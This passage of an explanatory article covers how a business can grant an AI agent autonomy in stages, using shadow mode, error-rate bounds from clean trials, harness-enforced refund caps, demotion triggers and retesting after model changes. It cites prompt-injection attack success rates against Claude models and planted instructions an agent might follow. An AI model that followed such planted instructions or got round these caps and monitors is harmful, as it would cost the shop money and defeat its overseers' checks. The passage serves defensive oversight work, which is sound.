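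Suppose the shop collects 1,000 cases this way and the agent and the employee disagree on 50. A second employee reviews those 50 and finds that the agent was wrong in 30 and the first employee in 20. The agent then made at least 30 mistakes, or 3%. The true figure may be higher, because the agent and the first employee could have made the same mistake in some of the other 950 cases. Somebody should also check a sample of those.

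Shadow mode can reveal missing data, faulty connections and planted instructions that the agent would have followed. Customers' replies appear only in the next stage, when the agent does live work under approval.

During that period, Koch and Wellbrock recommend watching the override rate, the share of the agent's proposals that people change or reject. A very high rate suggests a poor agent or unclear rules. A very low rate may mean that the agent is excellent, or that approval fatigue has set in and nobody is reading the proposals. They therefore recommend checking the rate against audits of sampled cases, and also measuring the time employees spend quietly correcting the agent's work.

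Koch and Wellbrock's method for choosing a process needs more caution. It adds nine ratings from 1 to 5, with the rating for risk reversed, and treats a process that totals 38 or more as a strong candidate for a pilot. A process with the worst possible risk and top marks for everything else scores 8 × 5 + 1 = 41, so it would still qualify. They separately exclude some uses, such as large automatic payments and decisions about dismissing staff, and a company should apply those exclusions whatever the total.

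The plan is a proposal too. Koch and Wellbrock state that they report no new field study and that their framework still needs validation.

### Two agents in use at ExxonMobil

*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which ExxonMobil rates what an agent is able to do separately from what it is permitted to do. The company has deployed two agents, each one level below the highest level its abilities would allow.

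One of the agents finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could do the whole task without supervision, but a bad repair can corrupt the data that other systems use, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential steps. The other agent helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is only allowed to give advice, because its advice is hard to verify independently and nobody can correct a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

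The paper shows that a company can apply such levels to working systems. But it gives no error rates and no comparison with agents that had more freedom, so we can't tell how many mistakes the levels prevented. Anthropic's figures have a related limit, because they come from staged attacks and not from a count of wrong actions the agent took for the pilot's users.

### What 300 clean trials allow

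Neither CAGE-1 nor the 90-day plan sets a maximum error rate. A shop could write its own criterion, such as 300 test refunds without a mistake. If p is the chance that the agent gets a refund wrong and trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for Anthropic's detection software. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

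n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound is p ≈ 3/n. If the true error rate were higher than 3/n, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time.

With n = 300, the bound is 1%, so an agent that takes 2,000 actions a day could still average 20 wrong actions a day. Lowering the bound to one wrong action a day, or 1 in 2,000, takes 6,000 trials without an error. Koch and Wellbrock's plan includes 25 days of shadow mode, which would give a shop with 40 refund requests a day 1,000 trials and, if none had an error, a bound of 0.3%. A shop with four requests a day would get 100 trials, and an error-free record would give a bound of 3%.

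The developer has to fix the number of attempts in advance. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing the 300-trial test, but a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A pass is also weak evidence if the developer changed the prompt after each failure and reran the same 300 cases, since the new prompt may work only on those cases.

Requiring a perfect record also holds back good agents. An agent that errs once in 1,000 refunds would fail the 300-trial test 26% of the time. The developer could instead run 473 trials and allow one mistake. This gives the same 1% bound, and that agent would pass 92% of the time. The extra 173 trials are easy to run when the customers are invented.

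Trials are often less independent than they look. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, note that an agent may pass a test in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. A developer should therefore repeat each case, but running 30 cases ten times each does not test 300 different customers. If the agent always handles a given case the same way, the developer has only 30 trials, and the bound is about 10%. Anthropic's 123 launch cases similarly came from 29 scenarios. Huo and colleagues add that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, and that practitioners judge this project by project.

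### When live cases differ from the tests

The 3/n bound applies only to cases like those in the test. Suppose 90% of the shop's live requests resemble its synthetic tasks and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. The other 10% are of kinds nobody thought to include, such as a customer who paid partly with a gift card, and the agent gets 20% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029,

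or 58 wrong actions a day at 2,000 actions. More clean synthetic trials would tighten the estimate for the first group but would reveal nothing about the gift cards. The simulated vending machine had a gap of this kind, since its customers could never plead for a discount.

Shadow mode reduces the problem because it uses real cases, though a sample from a quiet month may not resemble a busy one like December. Attacks are harder to sample because attackers, unlike customers, choose their messages to exploit the agent's weaknesses and can resend any that work. Even if 3,000 attempted attacks all failed, that would only bound the success rate of similar attacks.

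### A cap that holds at any error rate

The shop can avoid relying on an estimated error rate for its largest losses. Suppose the harness allows the agent 25 refunds a day of at most $50 each and passes every other request to an employee. The most the shop can lose to wrong refunds in a day is

25 × $50 = $1,250,

whether the agent errs once in 1,000 cases or every time. Like GitHub's limits on outputs, the cap holds even when live cases differ from the tests. It depends only on the harness counting correctly, so all copies of the agent must share one counter, and the harness must reserve a place in the count before each payment, as with an idempotency key.

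The most a shop could lose is the daily cap multiplied by the number of days until somebody notices the problem. If nobody checks the refunds for 30 days, the loss could reach $37,500. A shop that checks every day can therefore set a higher cap than one that checks once a month. Harm from emails would need a separate limit, because the cap only covers money.

Under the cap, a shop with 2,000 refund requests a day would pass at least 1,975 of them to people. The cap is still useful as a stage, because 25 live refunds a day provide 300 real trials in 12 days, with a total possible loss of $15,000. If employees check all 300 and find no mistakes, the shop has a 1% bound from real cases and could raise the cap to, say, 100 a day. It would then risk up to $5,000 a day, and could decide whether the saved work is worth that risk. The harness should choose the 25 requests at random, because an agent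 that receives only the easy ones will seem more reliable than it is.

### Returning an agent to an earlier stage

Promotion criteria are of little use if an agent can never lose the access it gains. Claude in Chrome has a small automatic form of demotion. In "Automatically approve" mode, if the classifier keeps blocking Claude's actions, the extension goes back to asking the user before each step. Zheng and colleagues similarly allow the data-repair agent to return to an advice-only role if conditions change, without a new assessment of its abilities.

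The number of mistakes that triggers a demotion should depend partly on how many the shop expects. Suppose the shop has accepted an error rate of 0.1%. At 2,000 actions a day, it should expect an average of two mistakes. If a single mistake triggered demotion, the agent would lose its access on 86% of days. A threshold of seven mistakes in a day would cause a false alarm about once in 220 days. If the error rate rose to 1%, or 20 mistakes a day, the agent would almost certainly reach that threshold on the first day.

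That calculation assumes somebody finds every mistake. If employees check a random 100 of the 2,000 actions, then at the higher rate they will see an average of one mistake a day, and none on about 37% of days. The shop would then need a lower threshold, a larger sample or several days of results.

Some events should stop the agent the first time they happen. One is a payment to an account supplied in a message, because a check has failed and may fail again if other senders are using the same message. The agent should also stop if the ledger stops recording or the sandbox fails to start, because the evidence that justified its access is valid only if those controls work.

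Unusual behaviour can also be a warning before any mistake is known. AWS's *Predictable task execution* recommends comparing an agent's behaviour with a baseline, such as by checking for longer outputs or more tool calls than usual. At the highest maturity level it describes, software automatically quarantines an agent that behaves abnormally. A sudden rise in tool calls may only mean that a sale has brought in unusual requests, so it seems better to require approval for the agent's actions again than to shut it down.

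A new model version should reopen the question even if nothing has gone wrong. The 300 clean trials tested the old model, and a better general score doesn't make their results apply to the new one. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, earned much less than Opus 4.7 in the simulated vending business. In Anthropic's November test, with the August safeguards in place, attacks succeeded 11.1% of the time against Haiku 4.5 and 7.6% against Opus 4.5. Anthropic replaced Sonnet 4.5 with Haiku 4.5 as the extension's default in October 2025. The two models' attack success rates on this test differed by only 0.3 percentage points, but nobody could have known that without measuring it.

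The shop can keep using the old version while the new one repeats the synthetic tests and then runs in shadow mode on the same live requests. Employees need to review only the cases where the two versions' answers differ, plus a sample of the rest. The new version can then start with the cap of 25 refunds. A new prompt or tool needs a similar check, and AWS recommends comparing versions of a prompt before moving live traffic to the new one.

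Attackers can also make old test results out of date even if the agent hasn't changed. Opus 4.5, for example, was the same model when it did much worse on Anthropic's harder test. A promotion based on an attack test should therefore have an expiry date, after which the agent loses the extra access unless it passes a newer test.
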